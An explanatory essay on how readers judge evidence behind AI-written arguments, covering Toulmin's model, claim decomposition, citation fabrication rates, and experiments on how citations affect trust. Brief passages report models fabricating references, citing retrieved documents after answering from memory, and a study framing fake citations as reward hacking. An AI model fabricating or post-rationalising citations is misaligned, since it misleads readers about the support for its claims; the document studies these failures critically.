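# How readers judge the evidence behind fluent AI-generated arguments

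## What it means for an argument to be supported

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write more text. People use such models to draft reports, essays, policy memos and literature reviews. Much of the output is argument, with a conclusion, reasons for it, definitions, connecting words such as "therefore", and often numbered citations. Human writers use the same devices, but when a careful person adds a footnote, they have usually read the source. A language model can add one whether or not any evidence supports the sentence, and the text reads equally well either way.

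Judging such a text means asking how well its evidence supports its conclusion. That question has a fairly exact meaning, but readers can easily answer a similar one by mistake.

### Truth, support, persuasion and polish

A claim is a statement in the text that a reader can accept or reject on its own. Whether it is true depends on the facts. Evidential support is how much the evidence given in the text raises the likelihood that the claim is true. Persuasiveness is how far the text moves readers towards accepting the claim, which varies from reader to reader. Polish is correct language, good organisation and a professional tone, whatever the evidence.

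Whether a claim is supported is a separate question from whether it is true. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document about Berlin's night-life. The claim is true, but the document does not support it. They also describe the reverse case, in which a model accurately reports a mistaken document, so the claim is false even though the citation supports it.

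In probability theory, evidence *E* supports a claim *C* when P(*C*|*E*), the probability of the claim given the evidence, is higher than P(*C*), its probability beforehand. This happens exactly when P(*E*|*C*) is greater than P(*E*|not-*C*), meaning that the evidence is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of these last two probabilities measures how far the evidence should move a reader. In an invented example, a reader who gives the claim a 50% chance meets a finding that would turn up 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 4, and the reader should now give the claim an 80% chance. Nobody has such numbers for an ordinary paragraph, but a reader can still ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false.

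Polish is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is right than when it is wrong, so that the ratio of the two probabilities is above 1. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that readers often take style as a sign of knowledge, and that with human authors they have some reason to. A person who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so for human writing the ratio is somewhat above 1. Chatbots are trained to produce text that resembles existing expert writing, so they sound expert whether or not the content is right, and the ratio falls towards 1. A reader who gave a chatbot's claim a 50% chance of being right before considering its polish should stay at about 50%.

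Magnus also makes the much stronger claim that a chatbot models only discourse and so cannot be an authority on any subject. That is open to dispute, and the article's chatbot examples date from 2023. The point about style doesn't depend on this claim, because even if a model were right nine times in ten, its wrong answers would probably read as smoothly as its right ones.

An argument can likewise be persuasive without being supported. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a small program to predict which of two answers an evaluator would prefer, using only surface features of the citations and not whether the cited works existed. The program favoured the output of post-trained models (those tuned after initial training, for instance to follow instructions) 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity. A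 program is a poor stand-in for a human reader, so the result only describes the preferences of a judge who counts citations without opening them.

### Toulmin's six elements

If support is a relation between evidence and claim, it helps to name its parts. Logic textbooks traditionally name two, premises and conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought two were too few, and he replaced them with six in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, Verheij (2009) presents the standard illustration, about a man called Harry, as a series of challenges to a speaker.

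Suppose a speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. When a listener asks what the claim is based on, the speaker gives grounds, the facts or findings offered in support of it (Toulmin called them "data" in 1958). Here the only ground is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener may accept this and still ask how it supports the claim. The speaker then needs a warrant, the stated or unstated reason why the grounds bear on the claim. In this case, the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin insisted that a warrant is a rule permitting the step from grounds to claim, and that adding more facts about Harry would not provide one.

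A listener can also challenge the warrant itself. Backing is whatever shows that the warrant holds, here the statutes on the nationality of people born in British colonies. Because the warrant holds only generally, the speaker should add a qualifier, a word that marks how strong the step is, as in "Harry is *presumably* a British subject." A rebuttal is a circumstance that would defeat the step even if the grounds are true. For example, Harry's parents might both have been aliens, or he might have become a naturalised American.

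Separating warrants from their backing is useful because a warrant's wording can hide what kind of backing it has. Toulmin compared three warrants. One lets a speaker infer that a particular whale is a mammal, another that someone from Bermuda is British, and another that someone from Saudi Arabia is Muslim. All three have the same grammar in Toulmin's wording, but the first rests on a system of classification, the second on law and the third on statistics about religious belief. Someone checking them would have to look in three different places, and would have different degrees of confidence about any particular whale, Bermudan or Saudi.

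One objection is that an argument needs only two parts if the speaker writes the warrant down as another premise. Toulmin accepted this for some arguments. If every sister of Jack's is red-haired, and Anne is his sister, then Anne must be red-haired. But this is certain only for someone who can see all the sisters at that moment, and that person could just look at Anne. Otherwise, she may have dyed her hair, or it may have gone white. Toulmin held that most practical arguments likewise establish a presumption that new information can overturn. Philosophers of the time were largely critical of his scheme, but teachers of argumentation took it up from the 1970s, followed by researchers in artificial intelligence and law.

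Every fact in an AI-written argument can be accurate and the conclusion still unsupported, because nothing justifies the step from the facts to the conclusion. Writers of all kinds leave unstated the warrants that would justify this step, and the omission is hard to notice in fluent prose.

### How a citation gets into model output

In Toulmin's terms, a citation points to grounds. Two citations that look identical on the page can be produced in quite different ways, and three ways cover most cases. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on the subject and mainly distinguished models that cite from what training stored in their parameters from systems that bring in outside documents.

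**Writing from memory.** With no document to hand, the model produces a reference the same way it produces the rest of the sentence, as a plausible continuation of the text. Sometimes the reference is real. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and 14.9% were correct in every field they checked. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% of responses naming a paper that could not be found and 31.8% correct in every field. The errors are hard to spot at a glance. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time but the list of authors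 only 51.7%, typically because the model kept the true first author and invented the rest. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers, including the correctly cited ones, supported the passages.

Asking a model for sources can increase fabrication. Naboulsi put 900 questions in law, science and medicine to open models and found that requesting citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained versions than in untuned ones (41.5 points in an enlarged set of models). A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer had a smaller effect. The study is a single-author preprint, and Naboulsi concedes that simple instruction-following could explain the pattern. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that, without internet access, several 2026 models cite far more than their 2025 predecessors, and that fake references per response rise with the number of citations.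 It tentatively suggests that training with search tools builds a habit of citing that persists when the tools are unavailable.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model writes its answer. The user can also paste in the documents, and the difference doesn't matter here. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits each supplied plain-text or PDF document into sentences and links every citation in the answer to an exact range of characters or pages, so a reader can at least be sure that the cited passage exists.

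Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* when the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. A model may meet the first two conditions but fail the third by answering from memory and then picking a retrieved document that agrees. They call this post-rationalisation, and in their 2024 experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the passages they retrieve. They took a value that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, such as a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that used the passages should then report the false value, so one that repeats the original must have drawn on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the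 claims they could test came from memory. The figure depends on how far the false date is from the original. For one model, it rose from 4.6% when the date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Neither study establishes the rate in today's large commercial systems, but both show that a model with a document in view can rely on it and doesn't always do so.

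**Attaching after writing.** The model drafts first, and a later step looks for sources that fit the finished sentences. Because the source played no part in producing the sentence, Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design. A passage found afterwards can still support a claim as strongly as one found before. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2025) compares citing during writing with citing afterwards and recommends the latter, combined with good retrieval, for most high-stakes uses. However, because the search looks for agreement with a finished sentence, it may miss sources that contradict it.

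Products can mix these routes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool in which several agents search the web, a lead agent assembles their findings, and a separate agent then decides where citations belong in the finished report. The report draws on retrieved material, but its citations are matched to sentences after the text is written. A reader usually can't tell from the page which route produced a citation. Reading the source will show whether it supports the sentence, but not whether the model used it to write the sentence.

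### Trust, reliance and a passage to judge

Three more terms describe how readers respond to a text. Processing fluency is how easy the text feels to read and understand. Over-trust is accepting a claim or argument more than its evidence justifies, even if the claim happens to be true. Reliance is acting on a text or adopting its content, which is different from saying that one trusts it.

Readers can report less trust in a text without editing it more. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answer into claims and marks those without evidence in the source papers. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with an ordinary citation display. They reported less trust with the new interface but changed the text no more than with the ordinary display. The amount of editing is a rough measure of checking,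 since someone may check a sentence carefully and find nothing to change, but a study that asked only about trust would have missed the discrepancy.

The following passage is invented, and so are its two sources. Later sections use it to work through each method of checking.

> Learning is durable when it survives a delay. In a trial of 120 pupils, those who took weekly quizzes scored 9 points higher than those who reread their notes [1]. A second study confirms the pattern in adults [2]. Therefore, schools should replace homework with weekly quizzes.

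After reading the passage once at normal speed, you can write down your answers to three questions before going on. Is the recommendation in the last sentence right, as far as you can tell? How well does the evidence in the passage support it, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as evidence could)? If you ran a school, would you act on it?

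## Breaking a passage into claims, evidence and links

The second question at the end of the last section asks for one score covering four quite different sentences. The quiz passage contains a definition, two reports of research and a recommendation, and a reader who finds the research impressive may credit the recommendation with it. Taking the passage apart lets the reader judge each part separately. This first procedure doesn't require opening any source, and it has four steps:

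1. Rewrite each sentence as one or more separate claims.
2. Mark the claims that need support.
3. Next to each of those, write down the grounds offered for it, such as a citation or an earlier sentence.
4. Write out the link, which is whatever must be true for those grounds to support the claim. For an inference, this is Toulmin's warrant.

| Sentence | Claims | Needs support? | Grounds offered | Link from grounds to claim | Verdict |
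|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning is durable when it survives a delay. | "Durable" means surviving a delay. | No, as a definition | None | None, unless a later claim depends on durability | |
| 2. In a trial of 120 pupils, those who took weekly quizzes scored 9 points higher than those who reread their notes. | The same, as a single claim | Yes | First citation | The cited source reports this trial and this result. | |
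| 3. A second study confirms the pattern in adults. | In a second study, adults who took [weekly] quizzes scored higher than adults who [reread their notes]. | Yes | Second citation | The cited source made the same comparison and found a difference in the same direction. | |
| 4. Therefore, schools should replace homework with weekly quizzes. | (a) Schools should introduce weekly quizzes. (b) Schools should stop setting homework. | Yes, both | Sentences 2 and 3 | Schools should use whichever activity raises scores more, and weekly quizzes raise scores more than homework does. | |

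The reader fills in the verdict column only after checking the sources and testing the links, which later sections cover. But the last row already shows a gap, because both pieces of research concern rereading notes and homework first appears in the conclusion.

### Writing out the link

The link for sentence 4 should be a premise that the reader can check. "If quizzes beat rereading in two studies, schools should replace homework with quizzes" makes the argument logically valid, but it gives the reader nothing to check, because a conditional like this can be written for any argument. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) faced this problem in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, when they asked annotators to find arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration. Their guidelines rule out a conditional that only restates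 the step. The annotator has to find a recognisable pattern of reasoning, such as argument from authority or from cause to effect, and write down the premise that completes it. In one of their examples, a person refuses the Covid vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The missing premise is that vaccines cause infertility, a factual claim that anyone can look up.

For the quiz passage, this approach gives a general rule (schools should use whichever activity raises scores more) and a missing fact (weekly quizzes raise scores more than homework does). A teacher might dispute the rule, since homework may have other purposes. The missing fact needs evidence, which the passage doesn't provide.

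A reader who supplies a premise can choose an unfairly weak one and then refute it. Homework in these schools may consist of rereading notes, and if so, the trial is relevant to homework. When two links are plausible, it is safest to write down both and start with the one that makes the argument stronger.

There is some evidence that people object less to a premise when it is implied than when it is stated. Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues (2020), whose study Pastor and Oostdijk describe, examined Italian campaign slogans from 2006. When the slogans only implied contestable claims, such as that the Left would introduce property taxes, voters mostly did not object. They resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them outright.

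### How finely to split

Sentence 4 is too coarse to judge as a single claim. A school could add quizzes and keep homework, so the evidence might support one half of the recommendation and not the other, and a single verdict would hide that difference. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports the same problem in a collection of scientific claims, where the most common failure was that several supported parts masked one contradicted part.

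*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives a test for whether a split is complete. The parts must be individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so that the whole claim is true exactly when every part is true:

*C* ≡ *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ

Replacing homework with quizzes means introducing the quizzes and dropping the homework, so the split in the table passes.

Sentence 2 could be broken into six pieces that are too small: there was a trial; it had 120 participants; they were pupils; some took weekly quizzes; some reread their notes; one group scored 9 points higher than the other. All six would still be true if the pupils who reread their notes had done better, so the split loses the comparison that was the point of the sentence.

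Splitting also has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim per state, then further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists." They ran four automatic methods on the same AI-written answers, and the methods' averages ranged from 2.85 to 4.64 claims per sentence, excluding sentences where a method found none. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier research found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting claims before checking them.

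Splitting a claim can even make checking less accurate. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models check claims by looking separately for evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how. (Their "warrant" is the cited evidence, not Toulmin's rule of inference.) In the worst case, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points compared with checking the claim directly. Each piece of evidence could match its own question even if the pieces together did not describe the event in the claim. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across the ten comparisons where splitting had lowered it. Dey and Collomosse attribute the loss to the fixed set of questions rather than to splitting itself, and the loss may be smaller in larger models. Human readers can do a similar recheck quickly by rereading the original sentence after judging the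 parts and asking whether the evidence supports all of it at once.

*PACE* (2026) offers a workable rule for when to stop splitting, though its task is different: storing facts about a user. Its instructions define "atomic" as one indivisible unit of knowledge, not the shortest possible piece of text, and keep details of the same assertion together. By that rule, sentence 2 is a single comparison and should stay whole, since anyone who checks it against its source will see the number of pupils anyway.

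A claim also has to keep enough context to mean what it meant in the passage. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulations. A checker who sees only "John Smith supports government regulations" might judge the claim false after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare. They propose writing a second version with as much context as possible, looking for evidence for each version, and comparing the verdicts. The missing context is a problem only if the verdicts differ.

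In the quiz passage, "the pattern" in sentence 3 is unclear on its own, so the table spells it out. Square brackets, which Metropolitansky and Larson also use, mark words that the reader has inferred. These words need particular care when the reader opens the source, because the second study may have used daily quizzes, or compared quizzes with no studying at all.

### Which claims need support

Fact-checkers usually keep only statements that evidence could show to be true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to leave out advice, opinion, speculation and interpretation, along with most sentences that only introduce or sum up others. This suits fact-checking, but someone judging an argument has to keep its conclusion, whatever its form. "Schools should replace homework with weekly quizzes" is advice, so no single observation could show it to be false, but it still needs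 grounds because it is the claim a school would act on.

A definition needs no evidence if it only states how the writer will use a word. It becomes a claim if it also describes the world, as in "Durable learning, which only testing produces, survives a delay." Sentence 1 is only a definition, but it has a row because a later claim may rely on it. In a passage about durable learning, readers may assume that the 9 points come from a delayed test, although the passage doesn't give the test's date.

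Common knowledge is harder to mark because it depends on the audience. Most readers need no citation for "Many schools set homework." Pastor and Oostdijk point out that leaving out what everyone accepts is normal and efficient, but that doubtful premises escape notice in the same way. A reader can mark a common-knowledge claim "accepted without support" instead of deleting it, and change the mark if the conclusion turns out to depend on the claim and a reasonable person could deny it.

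### Naming the kind of support

Sentences 2 and 4 both have grounds. A source could state the result in sentence 2 directly, but the recommendation in sentence 4 goes well beyond anything a trial reports. Tools that check AI answers usually give only a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is "grounded" in its sources. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that this label does not show how a source supports a statement, which readers need to know to decide what to check most carefully.

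One test used a report on a fictional company, Acme, that gave total revenue for a quarter as $847.2 million. When four commercial systems were asked for Acme's revenue in that quarter, one repeated the figure, another quoted it with the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth reworded the sentence and wrote "revenue" for "total revenue", which may not be what the user meant. A yes-or-no check would pass all four. The problem is worse with a question such as "Is Acme doing well?", because the system has to decide what counts as doing well, and no line in the report defines it.

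Sarkar and colleagues therefore propose sorting statements by their support relation, or how the source supports the statement, and list five candidate relations. Most of the examples below are theirs and assume a source that reads "The cat sat on the mat"; the inductive example is invented.

| Support relation | Statement | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "The cat sat on the mat." | Whether the words match |
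| Paraphrase | It sat on the mat. | Whether the meaning is the same |
| Deduction | The cat is able to sit. | Whether the statement must be true if the source is |
| Induction | The cat likes the mat. | How strongly the source suggests it |
| Support that depends on added assumptions | An animal sat on the mat. | Whether the assumption holds (here, that a cat is an animal) |

Quotation and paraphrase describe what happened to the wording, and the other three describe kinds of inference. None of these categories covers synthesis, where a statement combines several passages or documents. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether a relation should connect a statement to one excerpt, to a set of excerpts, or to a structure that also records where the excerpts disagree. Until someone settles this, a reader who sees "studies agree that quizzes work" can list each study as separate grounds and treat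 the agreement as an inductive claim.

Sarkar and colleagues are proposing a taxonomy, and their only evidence for it is the Acme query and the cat example. They have not yet tested whether annotators can tell the categories apart or whether the labels help readers, and they plan to keep only distinctions that pass both tests. The cat example suggests that deduction is hard to separate from added assumptions, because getting from "the cat sat" to "the cat is able to sit" also requires assuming that whatever does something is able to do it. Sarkar and colleagues concede that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise.

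The categories are still useful as a rough guide to how much effort a claim takes to check. In the quiz passage, sentence 2 should be a quotation or a paraphrase, which a reader can check by finding the right page. The word "confirms" in sentence 3 involves induction from two studies. Sentence 4 depends on added assumptions, so checking the two citations would not settle it.

### How well people and models agree

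Two careful readers will probably fill in the table differently. Researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Some use F1, which measures the overlap between two people's selections from 0 to 1 but doesn't correct for chance.

People can agree fairly well on whether a sentence contains a claim. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators reached an alpha of 0.80 on 60 sentences of scholarly text. Practice seems to help, since Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators went from 0.44 to 0.72 after two practice rounds in which they discussed their disagreements.

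Annotators tend to agree less on where a claim or argument begins and ends. For contributions to French public consultations, *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.71 when annotators' segments only had to match loosely, and 0.41 when they had to match strictly. *ClaimPT* (2026) reports about 0.50 for claims in Portuguese news articles. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two annotators counted the arguments in 50 legal submissions and got the same number for only one submission, apparently because one of them consistently drew the boundaries of an argument more broadly.

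Results for labelling the parts and their relations are mixed. The scholarly annotators who agreed well on which sentences contained claims reached only 0.46 on the relation each claim asserted. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), which uses parallel versions of texts in Switzerland's national languages, reports 0.62 for how one statement relates to another. Its Italian annotators used the label "claim" 42.0% of the time and its French annotators 25.8%. By contrast, *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports 92% agreement on splitting (not corrected for chance) and a kappa of 0.85 on logical relationships. High agreement is evidently possible, but the studies differ too much in their texts and labels to show why some reached it and others didn't.

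Even trained people find it difficult to identify the unstated parts of an argument. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators had an agreement (alpha) of 0.52 on whether a tweet contained an argument with a missing part. Agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 between batches of tweets, depending mostly on who was annotating rather than on the tweets. The annotators also reported that their work got noticeably worse after about two hours of annotating in a day.

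Some high agreement figures come from people who started with the same draft. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators' lists of claims overlapped with an F1 of 0.86, but the annotators were editing lists that a machine had produced. Pastor and Oostdijk likewise found that people who reviewed existing annotations agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another. Two people auditing the same passage should therefore fill in the table separately before they compare notes or look at a model's version.

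Models are good at extracting claims that stay true to the text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader couldn't interpret without more context. Models do less well at identifying arguments. In the legal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's argument counts correlated at 0.55 with the human reference counts, and it labelled the type of the last argument correctly 60% of the time.

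However, the human labels are not a reliable standard. Agreement among the legal annotators on argument types had a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.49. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which GPT-4o and o3-mini disagreed with a dataset's labels, and found that the annotators were wrong in a significant portion of them. When a model and a person split a passage differently, the reader has to reread the passage to decide which is right.

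### What automatic decomposition misses

A tool built for fact-checking may discard the conclusion of an argument. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines include a sentence that uses Jane's experience at a networking club to argue that industry events can help new businesses. The only factual claim they take from it is that Jane had an experience at the club. By the same rules, a tool would probably keep sentences 2 and 3 of the quiz passage and drop the recommendation. If the sources supported both sentences, the tool could report that every claim was supported without having examined the recommendation, which matters most. Definitions can be lost too. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) had a model label argumentative texts with Toulmin's elements, using a scheme that excludes definitions and transitions as non-argumentative.

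Checking claims one at a time also misses what their order implies. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of stories and rearranged the events to mislead. In one story, Mike is violent before Amy leaves him and goes out with John. The rearranged version makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence, though each event is still accurate. They then measured how often a checker would score the accurate summary above the misleading one, with 50% as chance. GPT-4o mini got 50.45% when it verified each fact separately and 64.23% when it judged the whole text at once, the best result among the existing methods they tested. Newer models may do better with whole texts, but a method that checks each fact alone has no information about the order of events.

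Unstated warrants are the most serious omission, and the usual standard for a good split makes it almost inevitable. Metropolitansky and Larson require every extracted claim to be true if the text is true. Every sentence about the research in the quiz passage could be true even if homework raised scores more than quizzes do, so an extractor that listed the missing link would be making an error by that standard. Yet when Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators found that an argument was missing a part, the part was usually a premise (87.5% of cases) and otherwise a conclusion. A small model trained on their labels detected arguments that had missing parts, with an F1 of 0.61, though it is far less capable than current language models.

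Some systems do look for links. *TRUST Agents* (2026) asks a model to return the separate claims, a logical formula that joins them and any causal connections, including hidden causal assumptions. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for one, two or three intermediate premises to connect them. It used the same method to generate premises that contradicted the claim or left it unsupported. A model can therefore help fill in the link column, but it will write a connecting premise when asked, whether or not that premise is true.

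## How citations change readers' trust

Sentences 2 and 3 of the quiz passage each cite a source. Until readers open the sources, they know only that each sentence has a citation, which is weak evidence that it is true. Citations still seem to make readers trust an answer more. Some researchers study this by adding citations to answers and asking people how much they trust the answers. Others ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then analyze which features the winning answers tend to have.

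### An experiment with random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, and GPT-4 answered them in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five, and assigned those who saw citations either valid or random ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

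The website's software, not GPT-4, added the citations. After GPT-4 answered, the software searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and attached the first result, or the first five, as bracketed numbers like those in the quiz passage. In the random condition, it instead attached web addresses from earlier participants' questions. Participants could see an address by moving the mouse over its number. The procedure included no check that the "valid" pages supported the answer, so "valid" means only that Google ranked them as relevant.

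The same model wrote the answers for every group, so answers with citations were no more likely to be right than answers without them. The presence of citations therefore had a ratio of 1, in the sense used in the first section, and should not have changed readers' trust. The only other difference between the groups was a short delay while the software searched, which may have made the cited answers seem more carefully researched.

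Uncited answers received an average rating of 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five citations 8.17. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised ratings by 0.394 points, but that this gain was 0.268 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving a net gain of about 0.13 points. These effects are modest on a ten-point scale. For comparison, answers to factual questions scored 0.374 points higher than answers to other questions.

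Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but their evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. They report no test of whether the net gain of 0.13 points for random citations differs from zero. The raw averages imply a larger gain of about 0.26 points, if answers with random citations scored 0.268 points below those with valid ones, because cited answers as a whole scored about 0.41 points above uncited ones. It isn't clear why the two figures for the gain differ.

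The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers answers whose citations participants checked. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers with checked random citations and 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). But participants checked fewer than 200 answers in total, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

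A further problem is that the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten. Some people give high ratings to everything, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies the standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. Ding and colleagues don't report *ρ*. If it were 0.3, the standard errors would nearly double. The gain of 0.394 would then be 2.3 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of about 2, but the loss of 0.268 would be only 1.6. So the finding that citations raise trust would probably survive, while the finding that people trust random citations less might not. If people in fact trust both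 kinds equally, the abstract is right after all, but this experiment can't settle the question.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes an experiment by Li and Aral (2025) in which citations also increased trust, whether or not they were valid or relevant.

### How often readers check

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. This overstates how often they verified anything, because hovering the mouse over a citation number, which revealed a web address, counted as a check. An address can show that a page is about something else, but not whether the page supports the answer.

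More participants checked at least once when shown five citations (59 of 101) than when shown one (24 of 96). Readers may check more when there are more citations, although it is also easier to move the mouse over one of five numbers by accident.

Ding and colleagues found that participants had less trust in the answers they checked. Participants chose which answers to check, so they may have checked the ones they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means monitoring them less. Their abstract describes the result as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which could be misread as saying that checking lowers trust.

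Consistent with that explanation, participants who checked a random citation did not rate later answers noticeably lower. If seeing an unrelated address had shaken their trust in the chatbot, those ratings should have dropped. To measure the effect of checking itself, researchers would have to randomly assign which participants see the source.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined how often people checked references on nine commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers asked 12 undergraduates to put set questions to each system and judge the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of checking, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5, including for systems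 whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

These students were told to judge accuracy, so they had more reason to check than most chatbot users. But nothing depended on the answers, and the students may have already known some of them, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate, and neither study used logs from a commercial product, which would show how often people open citations when they need the answer.

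Readers sometimes have good reason to leave a citation unopened, since checking takes time and many answers don't matter much. Ding and colleagues suggest that a citation can increase trust just by making it possible to check, even if the reader never does. With a human author, this trust is partly reasonable, because someone who invents a source risks being caught. But if nearly everyone relies on someone else to check, that risk is small and the citation offers little reassurance.

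### From votes to coefficients

Much larger collections of evidence come from websites where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers usually analyse these votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends on the difference between their strengths, *D*:

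P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᴰ)

When the two are equally strong, *D* is 0 and each wins half the time. When *D* is 1, A wins 73% of the time. The analysis finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

To study citations, researchers add a term for them:

*D* = (strength of A − strength of B) + *γd*

Here *d* is how far answer A exceeds answer B on some feature, such as the number of citations, and *γ* (gamma) is the coefficient for that feature. Researchers generally rescale *d* so that one unit is a standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature win more often than you would expect from the strengths of the models.

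Suppose two equally strong models each write a version of the quiz passage, and version A has one standard deviation more citations than version B. Version A would win 55% of votes if the coefficient were 0.2, while the extra citations would make no difference if it were 0.

A coefficient describes a correlation, which may have several causes. Answers with more citations may also be more thorough, so unless the analysis controls for thoroughness, the citation coefficient may reflect both. Voters also choose the answer they prefer overall, rather than rating how much they trust it.

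### Web users and researchers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,600 votes on answers from models that search the web. The voters were members of the public in 136 countries who asked their own questions. They tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

The researchers then examined whether voters preferred answers whose citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a language model split each answer into claims paired with their citations. The model labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it, and human experts checked some of the labels. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seem to have favoured both almost equally. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not statistically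 significant, so the data showed no clear preference for or against them and don't establish that voters noticed the contradictions.

Users would have had to read the cited page closely to notice some of these irrelevant citations. Miroyan and colleagues read through examples and found sources that were only loosely related and claims that differed subtly from what the page stated.

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar platform for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Their voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who cast 20,832 votes after an hour of training. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.155), while answers with more irrelevant or contradicting citations, which Zhao and colleagues counted together, tended to lose (−0.154).

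Each percentage in this table is how often an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature would beat an otherwise evenly matched answer.

| Feature | Miroyan and colleagues: public | Zhao and colleagues: researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), counted together with contradicting citations |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant citations |
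| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Length of answer | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

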